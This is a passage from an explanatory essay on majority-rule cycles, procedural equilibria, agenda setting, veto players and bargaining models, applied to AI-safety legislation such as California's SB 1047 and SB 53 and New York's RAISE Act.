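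Norman Schofield's 1978 version covers smooth (differentiable) preferences and gives conditions under which the chain can follow a continuous path, in arbitrarily small steps. Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs. The number of issues matters more when steps must be small. Feld and colleagues suspect that limiting the size of each step would eventually stop a chain from moving outward if there are two issues, but not if there are three or more. They did not try to prove this.

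These theorems show which paths exist. They don't specify who makes proposals or how often, and they don't imply that a group will follow any particular path. For a group to follow the path in the table, someone would have to know all three parties' preferences and propose (9,5). C would have to vote for it over Q to gain a tenth of a point. B would have to vote for it without considering what might come next, because the path takes B from 4.12 to 8.25 away from its ideal point. Voters who look ahead, or who don't bother to support barely noticeable improvements, would stop the path at its first step.

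### Requiring more than a bare majority

A stricter decision rule can remove the cycles altogether. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found the exact requirement. Suppose that packages vary on $d$ issues, that the scales have end points, and that each voter's preferences are continuous and convex (a compromise between two packages is never worse for the voter than the worse of the two). Then some package is in the core, whatever the voters' ideal points, if and only if the number of votes needed to replace it is greater than

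$$\frac{d}{d+1}\,n,$$

where $n$ is the number of voters. The required share must exceed one half for one issue, two thirds for two and three quarters for three. For ten issues it must exceed ten elevenths, or about 91 percent.

In the example, two votes out of three equal the two-thirds threshold but do not exceed it, and the outcome still cycles. Only unanimity exceeds the threshold. Among 27 governments, a guarantee would require 19 votes for two issues and 21 for three.

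Grofman and Feld (1992), in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*, explain the threshold by counting winning coalitions, the groups large enough to decide. If two-issue voting has no core, there must be three winning coalitions with no member in common. In the example they are AC, BC and AB. If there are nine voters and a rule requires seven votes, each winning coalition leaves out at most two voters. Three coalitions together leave out at most six, so at least three voters belong to all of them. These three coalitions cannot take turns in a cycle, because a shared member would have to prefer each package to the one before it and also prefer the first package to the last. If the rule requires only six votes, each coalition can leave out three different voters, so the three coalitions may have no member in common. The smallest number of winning coalitions with no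 common member is the Nakamura number, and a core must exist whenever it exceeds the number of issues by more than one. If a party has a veto, it belongs to every winning coalition, so a core exists for any number of issues.

Securing Greenberg's guarantee means giving up a good deal of flexibility. Under unanimity, the core of the example is the entire triangle, which includes P, Q and R. Whichever of them the parties adopted would be final, and the rule would provide no basis for choosing among them.

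Greenberg's requirement allows for the worst possible arrangement of voters, and a lower one is enough when the arrangement is more orderly. Caplin and Nalebuff's *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) showed that a 64 percent rule eliminates all cycles, for any number of issues, if voters' attitudes are similar enough. Its conditions restrict both the form of individual preferences and the distribution of opinions across the population. Their *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) relaxed these conditions considerably and identified an unbeatable package, the mean voter's ideal point.

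The simplest case has a very large number of voters spread evenly over the triangle ABC. Their mean is (5,4). A proposal to make evaluations slightly shallower attracts everyone below a horizontal line just under that point. The part of the triangle above a depth of 4 is a smaller triangle two thirds as tall, with four ninths of the area, so at most five ninths of the voters (55.6 percent) support the change. No other proposal does better, because every straight line through the mean of an evenly filled convex region leaves at least four ninths of the area on each side. A bare majority could therefore replace (5,4), but a rule requiring 56 percent would protect it. For $d$ issues and an even spread, the largest possible share against the mean is

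$$1 - \left(\frac{d}{d+1}\right)^d,$$

which is 57.8 percent for three issues and never rises above $1 - 1/e$, or about 63.2 percent. That is the source of the 64.

The result describes electorates better than negotiations. Three parties at the corners of a triangle are not evenly spread, since nobody is in the middle, and A, B and C still cycle even though two votes out of three is 66.7 percent, which is more than 64 percent. A few dozen governments might come closer to the required distribution if their positions varied gradually, but two or three tight blocs would not.

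### The pull of the centre

The chain from Q to the status quo took three votes, but with other sets of ideal points it could take dozens to cover the same distance. The number depends on the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. McKelvey helped introduce the idea in 1984 and named it two years later. If a package passes Plott's test, all median lines meet there and the yolk is a single point. The larger the yolk, the further the group is from having a majority winner.

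For three voters, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle. Its radius is the triangle's area divided by half its perimeter. In the example, the radius is 18/9.71, or about 1.85, and the centre is at about (5, 3.85).

Feld and colleagues proved that a package defeats any other that is more than two yolk radii further from the centre. A single vote can therefore move the outcome outward by at most two yolk radii, which is 3.71 points in the example. Moving inward is much easier, because the group can get from any package to any other nearer the centre in at most two votes. Moving outward also gets harder with distance if each proposal must stay fairly close to the last. With a yolk of radius 1 and steps of at most 6 units, a package 2 units from the centre can lose to one 4 units out, but a package 10 units out can lose only to packages within about 10.6 units of the centre.

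When A and B were at (2,2) and (8,8), moving C slightly off the line between them, to (5,5.5), was enough to make McKelvey's theorem apply. But the yolk's radius in that case is only 0.18, so each vote can move the outcome outward by at most 0.35 points. The status quo is 5 points further from the centre of the original yolk than Q is. With the smaller yolk, moving 5 points outward would take at least 15 votes.

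Having more voters also usually makes the yolk smaller. In Grofman and Feld's example of nine voters evenly spaced around a circle, the yolk's radius is about 17 percent of the circle's, compared with 50 percent for three evenly spaced voters. But the yolk's size also depends on how the voters are arranged. If nine governments formed three tight blocs of three, the yolk would be about as large as it is for three governments.

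The uncovered set is a related attempt to identify which packages a group might plausibly choose. Package A covers package B if A defeats B, defeats everything B defeats, and at least ties everything B ties. A negotiator who wants to win has little reason to offer B, because A does at least as well against every rival. The uncovered set contains the packages that no other package covers. McKelvey showed in 1986 that several kinds of competition between proposers lead to outcomes in this set, and that the set lies within four yolk radii of the centre.

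In the example, four radii come to 7.42 points, enough to include almost every package on the two scales. Comparing each package outside the triangle with the triangle's nearest point narrows the set. That point is closer to all three ideal points, so every voter prefers it. It also defeats everything the outside package can defeat, because any voter who prefers the outside package to a rival also prefers the nearest point to that rival. Every package outside the triangle is therefore covered, including (9,5), (1,8) and the status quo. If negotiators never proposed covered packages, the chain back to no rules could not begin.

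By contrast, P, Q and R all lie inside or on the edge of both the triangle and the yolk. None of them covers another. Q defeats P, for instance, but loses to R, which P defeats. The tendency of majority outcomes towards the centre therefore rules out the extremes but leaves the original cycle intact. Evaluation depths of 2 and 5 are both central, yet laws requiring them would be very different for a developer to comply with.

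### Committees in the laboratory

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested these ideas with five-member committees that each chose a point in a two-dimensional space by majority vote. They fixed each member's preferences by paying that member more the closer the committee's choice came to the member's own best point. They then compared the results with predictions from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. When the preferences gave the committee a core, the core consistently predicted the outcome best.

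The success of that prediction raised a problem, which Plott and Rogerson describe in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule: Dynamic Theories and Experimental Results*. Nobody had adequately explained how committees find the core, and for most sets of preferences no core exists. Sauermann (2016) notes in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* that earlier experiments had shown majority decisions to be hardly less stable without a core, although such committees might have been expected to move from one outcome to another.

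The uncovered set is a possible explanation, because it exists even when there is no core. Researchers long could not test it properly because its exact shape is hard to calculate for more than a few voters. In 2006 William Bianco and colleagues used a computer search to estimate it for several earlier committee experiments, and found that most outcomes lay in or near it. Partly random proposals may produce a similar result. Grofman and Feld cite models in which outcomes under such proposals tend to settle in a small area around the yolk.

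Sauermann's own experiment makes the evidence for the core look weaker. Using two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences, he had committees make a series of decisions instead of one. Results moved away from the core as the experiment went on, and whether a core existed still made no noticeable difference. Perhaps the early committees stopped at the core partly because they decided only once. Governments that return to the same law every few years are closer to Sauermann's committees, although they also have advisers, memories and much more at stake.

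### How often politics cycles

The theorems of the 1970s alarmed some political scientists. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, describe colleagues who thought a science of politics was impossible if "anything can happen" under majority rule, and others who were calmer. The best-known conclusion was William Riker's, in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), that cycles are frequent and unavoidable, so phrases such as "what the majority wants" often refer to nothing. If, for every possible policy, a majority prefers some other, no government can carry out the majority's will. On Riker's account, voters can only remove officials from office.

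In one of Riker's cases, from 1956, the US House of Representatives amended a bill on federal money for school buildings so that segregated schools would get none, then rejected the amended bill. Riker argued that the original bill would have passed. That would mean majorities preferred the original bill to passing nothing, passing nothing to the amended bill, and the amended bill to the original. The House voted on the last two comparisons, but the first is Riker's inference about a vote that never took place.

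A year before Riker's book, Gordon Tullock had asked instead why there is so much stability. Legislatures pass budgets and leave most laws unchanged for years. Yet when a group divides a fixed sum by majority vote, there is always another division that all but one member would prefer. Tullock explained the stability by vote trading, and others have pointed to procedures that limit what reaches a vote.

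People often can't rank two similar options, or they lean towards what is already in place. *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025) shows that this can make a majority outcome stable. In the example, suppose each party votes for a change only if the new package is more than about 13 percent closer to its ideal point than the current one. The package (5, 3.73) is then stable. The directions from it to A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, and every package that a party would vote for lies within 60 degrees of the direction to its own ideal point. These ranges don't overlap, so no two parties agree on a replacement. The original cycle also breaks, because R is only 12.5 percent closer than Q to B's ideal point. For any number of voters and issues, a majority equilibrium exists if each voter's range is less than 45 degrees either way, which in the example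 means that each party requires an improvement of roughly 30 percent.

This departs only modestly from the usual assumptions, and it has some support from experiments in which people fail to rank options consistently. It is less clear whether it applies to a government with a negotiating team and a legal department. Such a team can measure small gains quite well, though it may still decide that a 10 percent improvement is not worth reopening a deal.

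In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases, disputed his reading of them and argued that real cycles are rare. He also thought that laboratory experiments had falsified the theorems, because the committees in those experiments reached stable decisions.

Ingham answers that Mackie confuses two meanings of "cycle". One is a sequence of events, in which a group adopts one policy, replaces it with another, and eventually returns to the first. The other is a pattern in preferences, in which some majority prefers a different policy whichever one is in place. McKelvey's theorems are about preferences. The experimenters gave some committees preferences with no majority winner to see what they would do. Those committees reached stable decisions, but this finding about their behaviour cannot falsify a theorem about their preferences.

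Ingham thinks the other evidence against cycles doesn't apply to the multi-issue case either. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues estimated majority preferences in large electorates and found no conclusive sign of cycles, but they studied finite sets of options, not packages that can vary continuously on several scales. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found that discussion brought participants in a deliberative poll closer to single-peaked preferences on one dimension, but a majority winner already existed before the discussion. Agreement about what the dimensions are would not be enough to prevent cycles, because participants would have to agree that there is only one.

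Ingham has the stronger logical argument in this exchange, but he does not show that cycles are common, and he says himself that the evidence is inconclusive. With infinitely many possible packages, no survey can ask about every pair, so researchers have to ask for ideal points and assume the rest of people's preferences. The number of dimensions they choose almost entirely determines the answer before they collect any data, because single-peaked preferences on one dimension guarantee a majority winner, while the corresponding assumption on two or more almost never allows one.

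## The view that procedure decides which package wins

A majority can prefer another package to the one in force and never get a chance to vote for it. Legislatures send bills to committees, restrict amendments and vote in a set order, so they never hold many of the votes that would make up a cycle. In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that such restrictions make majority decisions stable. He used the term "structure-induced equilibrium" for a package that no permitted vote can replace.

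Shepsle focused on how members are divided into committees, which issues each committee handles, and what amendments to a committee's proposal are allowed. Together these arrangements can prevent members from changing policy on several issues at once.

### Voting on one issue at a time

If A, B and C can change only one issue per vote, P at (5,2) is a structure-induced equilibrium. Q would defeat P, but nobody can propose it because it changes both issues.

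The rule also leads to P from other starting points. If the parties begin at R (6,5), A and C vote to cut coverage to 5, and A and B vote to cut depth to 2. The order of these votes doesn't change the result.

A and C might try to get around the rule by trading votes. C would help A reduce coverage from 5 to 4, and A would then help C increase depth from 2 to 3. But once coverage is down to 4, A is 2.00 away from the current package and would be 2.24 away from Q, so it has no reason to keep its promise. No court would enforce the promise either. C, expecting this, would refuse the trade unless it had some other leverage over A.

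P's stability depends on each proposal changing only one issue and each party having single-peaked preferences on that issue. Douglas Dion showed in 1992 that relaxing the assumptions behind Shepsle's result can remove the equilibrium. In the example, putting both issues under one committee and allowing open amendments is enough to remove it, because A and C can then propose Q. An advocacy group that prefers no evaluations to weak ones could also bring back cycles on depth alone.

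If preferences are not separable, an equilibrium may still exist, but the order of votes matters. Suppose the median party on both issues is a government with few expert testers, whose ideal package is (5,5), with coverage listed first and depth second. For each point that one issue is set below 5, the government's preferred position on the other rises by half a point. For each point above 5, it falls by half a point. Starting from no rules, a vote on coverage sets it at 7.5, and a vote on depth then produces (7.5, 3.75). If depth comes first, the result is (3.75, 7.5). Only (5,5) would remain unchanged after further votes on both issues.

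In *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces*, De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso (2010) compare two ways of voting issue by issue. Voters either settle the issues in a fixed sequence or vote on each one separately, in which case the solution is a package where every part is the majority's choice given the rest. They also show that two-issue voting generally has no majority winner, even when voters differ in only one characteristic. A single attitude, such as trust in AI developers, could therefore shape every party's position without producing a winner, for example if the parties' ideal points lay along a curve instead of a straight line.

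The result also depends on how the legislature defines the issues. It could vote on the total burden (coverage plus depth) and the balance (coverage minus depth) instead of on coverage and depth. The parties' favourite totals are 4, 10 and 13, with a median of 10. Their favourite balances are 0, 6 and −3, with a median of 0. The stable package is now (5,5), so evaluations are two and a half times as deep as in P, although the parties' preferences are the same.

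Feld and Grofman study how easily someone could manipulate group decisions of this kind. In the example, redefining the issues can produce quite different laws, but not extreme ones. Each issue-by-issue vote puts the outcome on a median line, and every median line passes through the yolk, the circle that marks the centre of the group. Two perpendicular median lines therefore cannot cross more than √2 yolk radii (2.62 points) from the yolk's centre.

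### The order of votes

Now suppose the parties may vote on whole packages, but only on P, Q and R. They vote first between two of these, then between the winner and the third. A sincere voter always votes for whichever of the two packages it prefers. A strategic voter considers what will happen in the next vote.

| First vote | The winner then faces | Sincere result | Strategic result |
|---|---|---|---|
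| P against Q | R | R | P |
| Q against R | P | P | Q |
| P against R | Q | Q | R |

With sincere voting, the package that enters last always wins. An agenda setter who wants R only has to hold it back until after the vote between P and Q.

Strategic voters would defeat that plan. In the first row, A prefers Q to P, but Q would lose the next vote to R, which is A's worst package. A therefore joins B in voting for P, which goes on to defeat R. The agenda setter still decides the outcome but needs a different order. To get R, it must put P against R first. B then votes for R, because P would lose to Q, which B likes least.

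Legislatures often add a final vote between the surviving package and no law. That would make no difference here, because B and C both prefer any of the three packages to no rules.

Foresight can also shorten the chain of votes that led from Q through (9,5) and (1,8) back to no rules. If the parties know this sequence in advance, B and C realise at the second vote that choosing (1,8) would leave them with no rules, so they keep (9,5). At the first vote they still prefer (9,5) to Q, so the process ends at (9,5). They avoid the worst outcome, but the agenda setter has still moved them far from the centre. To vote this way, they also have to know the order of votes and one another's preferences, which is a lot to expect in a negotiation where the text changes every week.

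### Offers that the others cannot amend

An agenda setter may also have a favourite package. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled a proposer who makes one offer that the voters must accept or reject. For example, no law might be 0 on a single scale of stringency, with the median party wanting 4 and the proposer wanting 9. The median party likes 8 as much as 0, since both are 4 points from its ideal. The proposer can therefore get a law at 8, or just below 8 if it needs to break the tie.

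If the others could amend the offer freely, the median party would bring it back to 4. The proposer's advantage comes from the ban on amendments and from how bad the fallback is for the median party. With an existing law at 3, the strictest acceptable offer would be 5. A developer that expects a strict proposer may therefore do better with a modest law already in place than with no law.

A bad fallback also helps proposers in the two-issue example. If the fallback is (0,0), any of the three parties could get its own ideal point by making a single offer that the others cannot amend. B and C would both accept A's (2,2), C would accept B's (8,2), and B would accept C's (5,8). Each proposal would have a majority, so the outcome would depend only on who made the offer.

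In David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model, a legislature divides a fixed sum, and rejecting an offer leads to another offer instead of ending the talks. With three parties, each has a one-in-three chance of proposing in any round, and an offer needs a majority to pass. If it fails, the parties draw a new proposer, and the delay multiplies the value of the sum by a discount factor, here 0.9.

Before a round begins, each party expects one third of the sum on average. Waiting for the next round is therefore worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 to each. The proposer needs one other vote, so it offers 0.3 to one party and nothing to the other. It keeps 0.7. For an odd number of parties *n* and a discount factor δ, the proposer's share is

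$$1 - \delta\,\frac{n-1}{2n}.$$

With 27 parties and the same discount factor, it would still keep about 57 percent.

No division of the sum is in the core, but the model still makes a definite prediction about the size of the shares, even though the proposer chooses its partner at random. This prediction assumes that parties do not reward or punish one another for earlier rounds. The model also fits a dispute over a budget better than one over a compute threshold, which two parties can't divide between them.

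### A second chamber or an executive veto

Procedure can create a core even when parties may propose any package. Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller showed in 1987 how a second chamber or an executive veto can do this. Suppose every change needs the votes of two of A, B and C, plus the consent of a governor whose favorite package is (5,0), which means moderate coverage and no mandatory evaluations.

| Package | Governor's distance |
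|---|---|
| P (5,2) | 2.00 |
| Q (4,3) | 3.16 |
| R (6,5) | 5.10 |

The governor blocks the changes from P to Q and from Q to R but accepts the change from R to P, so the cycle stops at P. No other package can replace P either, because every majority that wants to leave P wants deeper evaluations, which would move the outcome away from the governor's ideal point. The same is true of every package on the line between (5,0) and (5,2), so all of them are in the core.

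If any two of the three parties could override the governor's veto, the original cycle would return.

A second chamber can have the same effect, even if its members would cycle among themselves. For example, a second chamber whose three members want (3,1), (7,1) and (5,0) has no stable package on its own, because these points form a triangle. But a majority in the first chamber will leave any package between (5,1) and (5,2) only for deeper evaluations, and a majority in the second only for shallower ones, so the chambers cannot agree on a replacement. If the second chamber had the same ideal points as the first, requiring its consent would add no constraint, so the core would be empty again.

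George Tsebelis generalised the argument to what he called veto players, whose agreement is necessary for any change. Adding a veto player never increases the number of packages that can replace the status quo, and usually reduces it. This makes policy more stable, but the stable policy may be one that most parties dislike. A, B and C all prefer P to (5,0) in the example with the governor, but if (5,0) is already law, the governor can block the change.

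### When today's law is tomorrow's status quo

In the models of Romer and Rosenthal and of Baron and Ferejohn, bargaining ends when the parties adopt a proposal. That suits an annual budget, which expires, but a law on AI models stays in force until someone changes it, so it becomes the fallback in the next negotiation.

On the earlier scale, where the median party wants 4, if a strict proposer gets a law at 8, a later proposer who wants no law can offer 0, and the median party will again be indifferent. Accepting 8 today lets the other side move policy a long way later, so a median party that looks ahead has a reason to refuse. But once the law is at 4, no majority will support moving it.

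Duggan and Kalandrakis (2007), in *Dynamic Legislative Policy Making*, analyse this kind of bargaining for any number of issues. In each period of their model, a randomly chosen legislator proposes a policy, and the others accept it or keep the status quo. The winning policy, after a small random disturbance, becomes the next period's status quo. Legislators vote by comparing the whole series of policies likely to follow from each choice.

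The model has equilibria in which strategies depend only on the current situation. In a numerical example with five legislators and one issue, long-run policy is near the median legislator's ideal point most of the time. Baron had already proved that outcomes converge to the median in a version without random disturbances. Repeated revision thus weakens the power a proposer has in a single vote, at least when there is only one issue. But when legislators divide money, the agenda setter can still dictate the outcome even if they are fully strategic, according to earlier work by Kalandrakis that Duggan and Kalandrakis cite.

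They include the disturbance because no law can anticipate every contingency, and a law's effects change with circumstances even if its wording does not. For example, a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as developers train larger ones, without any vote to expand it. A party that was content with the original threshold may later want to reopen it.

### Disputes over the procedure itself

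William Riker objected in 1980 that if procedure determines the winner, the losers will try to change the procedure, and majority votes over procedures can cycle just as votes over policies can. For example, a rule that allows votes on only one issue at a time keeps P in place, but A and C both prefer Q and can vote to suspend the rule if a bare majority is enough.

Defenders of Shepsle's account reply that changing the rules is harder than changing a policy. Legislatures often require more than a bare majority to change their rules. An attempt may also fail, and those in control can punish the members who tried, for example by taking away their committee seats. In McKelvey's theorem, members face no penalty for making proposals.

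If the rule were removed, A would gain slightly from Q, but B and C could then replace Q with R, A's worst package. If A expects this, it will vote to keep the rule. Procedures can survive because members are unsure they would do better without them. This only partly answers Riker, since a party that expects to lose every future vote has little to fear from a change.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

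California's legislature can override a veto with the votes of two thirds of each chamber. For one bill in 2024, that required 27 senators (California State Senate, *Senate Supplemental File*, 2024). The legislature has 60 calendar days, excluding joint recesses, to consider a veto (California State Assembly, 2024). A bill therefore usually needs the governor's consent as well as a majority in each chamber.

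The legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in August 2024 after amending it at least six times since May, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some further-trained versions of those models. Developers would have had to test a model before release and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. They would also have needed an annual independent audit from 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had earlier proposed starting the audits in 2028.

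Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) by pointing out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state.

He also objected that the bill left out smaller, specialised models that might be equally dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems. Covering smaller models would make the law stricter and exempting basic functions would make it laxer, so his stated position does not fit at one point on a scale from lax to strict. He also wanted the rules to consider where people use a system, a separate issue from the model's size.

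After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to recommend an approach. SB 53 drew on the group's June 2025 report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists what legislators removed in September to meet opponents' concerns.

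| Matter | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 before the September 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold and scope | More than 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars in training costs; some further-trained models | Large developers defined by revenue above 100 million dollars; some models below the compute threshold included | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above 500 million dollars in revenue |
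| Updating the scope | A state agency, by regulation | The Attorney General, by regulation | The Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Evaluations | Required testing and a ban on release at unreasonable risk; yearly audits from 2026 | Developers explain how they assess risks; independent audits from 2030 | Developers publish and follow their own framework; no required audits |
| Disclosure of risks | Published safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Risk assessments of models in internal use made public | Published framework and release reports; summaries on internal use go confidentially to the state |
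| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Included some incidents that caused no harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger; fewer categories without actual harm |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of a model's training compute cost for a first serious violation, 30 percent after that | 10 million dollars | 1 million dollars |

The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. That was two more votes than an override requires in that chamber, though senators who support a bill will not necessarily vote to override their governor. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law.

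In the proposer model's terms, the legislature made an offer, the governor refused it, and the legislature then made one he would accept. If the legislature had known his limits, it would have had little reason to send him SB 1047, except to make a point. It learned more about those limits from the veto and the working group. But the committee attributes the September amendments to opposition concerns in general, including those of business groups, so the veto may explain only some of the amendments.

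This history also does not rule out a single scale from strict to lax. Most of the changes made the law laxer, as they would have if the parties had moved along that scale towards the governor's position. But the compute figure stayed at 10^26, and SB 53 added regular reports to the state on risks from models that developers use internally.

Riker expected parties to bargain over procedure as well, and the changes to who may update the law's scope support this. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have revised the compute threshold every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. SB 53 leaves revisions to the legislature, so the governor can veto each one. Anyone who wants to keep the threshold at 10^26 therefore has more opportunities to block a change than under SB 1047.

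### New York's RAISE Act

New York used its governor's veto differently. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on amendments with legislative leaders. The legislature enacted those amendments in 2026. This practice is common in New York and lets a governor use the threat of a veto to change individual provisions instead of accepting or rejecting the whole bill.

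The June version applied to developers that had spent more than 100 million dollars on computation to train models above 10^26 operations. The amended version uses California's 500-million-dollar revenue test instead. The June version would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced that ban with a requirement that developers publish and follow a safety framework, as in California. They also cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million for a first violation, and from 30 million to 3 million for later ones.

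Who drafts the final offer can change the outcome. Suppose policies lie on a single scale, with no law at 0, the governor's preferred law at 3 and the legislature's at 6. If the legislature makes the offer, it can get 6, because 6 and 0 are equally far from 3 and the governor is indifferent between them. If the governor makes the offer, the legislature will accept 3, which it prefers to no law. In practice, negotiation over amendments can end anywhere between 3 and 6, and the governor need not win on every issue. New York, for example, kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, while California allows 15 days in most cases. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

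## The view that packages are trades between parties with vetoes

In New York, the governor and the legislature could each stop the RAISE Act, so each had to offer the other something better than no law. If A, B and C each have a veto, the cycle among P, Q and R cannot start, because B refuses the change from P to Q, A refuses the change from Q to R, and C refuses the change from R to P.

The core under unanimity is the whole triangle formed by the three ideal points, because any change from a package inside it moves the outcome further from at least one party's ideal point. Unanimity therefore replaces the cycle with many stable packages, and the parties bargain over which one to adopt.

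### The party that needs a deal least

The status quo is no rules, so the parties compare every proposal with (0,0). The table shows how much closer each package brings each party to its ideal point.

| Package | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (5,2) | −0.17 | 5.25 | 3.43 | A refuses |
| Q (4,3) | 0.59 | 4.12 | 4.33 | All accept |
| R (6,5) | −2.17 | 4.64 | 6.27 | A refuses |

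B would gain most from P, and C would gain most from R. They get Q because A wants light rules. A's preferred position is only 2.83 points from having no rules, and it rejects any package further away than that. A gains very little from Q, but it would also lose almost nothing without a deal, while B and C would lose more.

The same limit applies to packages other than these three. Any party that could make a single offer, with no amendments allowed, would get its own ideal point under majority voting, but only A would under unanimity. The best package for B that A would accept is about (4.83, 2), and the best for C is about (3.26, 4.53).

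The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over no agreement, also favours A. If each party's loss equals its distance from the outcome, the solution is at about (2.8, 2.4), less than a point from A's ideal. For the same parties, the compromise model forecast (5, 4), which A would veto. That model approximates the Nash solution only when every party considers failure much worse than any likely agreement, which isn't true of A.

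A's advantage depends on the fallback. If failure to agree left strict state laws in force, equivalent to (8,8), A would be 8.49 points from the fallback and would accept P, Q or R, as would B. But C would be only 3.00 points away and would refuse all three, so the others would have to offer it deeper evaluations. A developer that opposes every proposed federal rule may still want a federal law if it likes the alternative even less.

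### Deadlock and holding out

Requiring unanimity can leave the parties with a package that most of them dislike. If R is already law, C can block a change to P even though A and B both prefer it. The parties can't reach a deal in this case, because any change would make at least one of them worse off.

Talks can also fail when every party would benefit from an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two governments that prefer either of two agreements to none but disagree about which is better. Each waits for the other to concede. Once they agree, either could gain briefly by cheating, so cooperation lasts only if the fear of losing future benefits outweighs that gain.

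Cooperation theorists had argued that governments cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because the threat of retaliation then deters them more. Fearon agrees that caring about the future makes agreements easier to enforce, but points out that it also makes the bargaining harder. If an agreement will last for decades, so will the advantage of getting the better version, so governments have reason to hold out longer for it.

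In one of his numerical cases, the better agreement is worth 1 more per year to a government than the worse one, and each year without an agreement leaves it 5 worse off than the worse agreement would. If governments discount the future by 10 percent a year, a permanent advantage of 1 per year is worth 10 today. A government is indifferent between waiting and conceding when the yearly rate at which its opponent concedes, multiplied by 10, equals the yearly loss of 5, so that rate is one half. When both governments concede at this rate, the average wait is one year, and they agree within a year about 63 percent of the time.

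If the discount rate falls to 5 percent, the same advantage is worth 20 today. Each government then concedes at a rate of one quarter per year, and the average wait doubles to two years. In general, the expected delay is

$$\tau = \frac{x - y}{r\,[\,1 + c_1 + c_2 - (x - y)\,]},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the yearly benefits of the two agreements to the government that prefers $x$, and the other government gets $1 - x$ or $1 - y$. The yearly costs of having no agreement are $c_1$ and $c_2$, and $r$ is the discount rate. As $r$ approaches zero, the delay grows without limit. The formula describes the equilibria in which the governments do not settle immediately, and Fearon notes that there are others in which they agree sooner.

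Governments rarely know how much the other side would lose if talks failed. In a second version of the model, each knows only its own loss, which lies between 1 and 2 per year. With a 10 percent discount rate, a government whose loss is 2 concedes at once, while one whose loss is 1.5 holds out for about four years. Waiting hurts the side that waits, so it is more convincing than claiming to need no deal. A developer that says it could do without a national standard may have to show this by letting a bill fail.

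Fearon cites research on actual negotiations, including the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, in which disputes over terms seem to have been a bigger obstacle than fear of cheating. He adds that this evidence may mislead, because governments that expect cheating have little reason to negotiate seriously. Researchers who study serious negotiations will therefore mostly find cases where cheating was not the main worry.

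The restriction to two agreements matters more, because real parties can usually propose a compromise. When they know each other's preferences and can offer any division of the benefits, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. When they don't, there is no clear theoretical prediction, and long delays remain possible. A negotiation over several AI rules allows many possible compromises, which should shorten hold-outs. But a government that needs several ministries to approve each new offer may not be able to make many offers.

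Fearon's argument also suggests that the parties would agree sooner on rules that expire. If the benefits of cooperation last only a few years, the parties have less to gain by holding out for better terms. AI rules may become outdated quickly, which would also reduce the gain from holding out. But a permanent law gives the parties more reason to hold out, because it becomes the status quo for the next negotiation even if its original threshold no longer matters much.

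### A trade between two parties

When parties differ in what they care about most, a package can give each of them more than an even split would. Suppose a regulator and a developer are negotiating over evaluation depth and disclosure, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The regulator wants 10 on both issues, and the developer wants 0. The regulator loses 3 for each point that depth falls below 10 and 1 for each point that disclosure does. The developer wants to protect its trade secrets, so it loses 3 for each point of disclosure and 1 for each point of depth. If they reach no agreement, each loses 30.

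| Package (depth, disclosure) | Regulator's loss | Developer's loss | Gain to each over no agreement | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split (5,5) | 20 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Trade (10,0) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 400 |
| Reverse trade (0,10) | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In the even split, each party loses 15 on the issue it cares about more and 5 on the other, for a total of 20. In the trade, each party gives way completely on the issue it cares about less and gets everything it wants on the other, so it loses only 10. Both prefer the trade, although neither has changed its mind about either issue.

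No other package has a higher product of gains. If depth is $e$ and disclosure is $t$, the regulator gains $3e + t - 10$ and the developer gains $30 - e - 3t$. The sum of the two gains is

$$20 + 2e - 2t,$$

which is at most 40, when depth is 10 and disclosure is 0. Two positive numbers that add up to no more than 40 have a product of at most 400, and they reach it only if both are 20. The trade gives exactly these gains, so it is the Nash solution.

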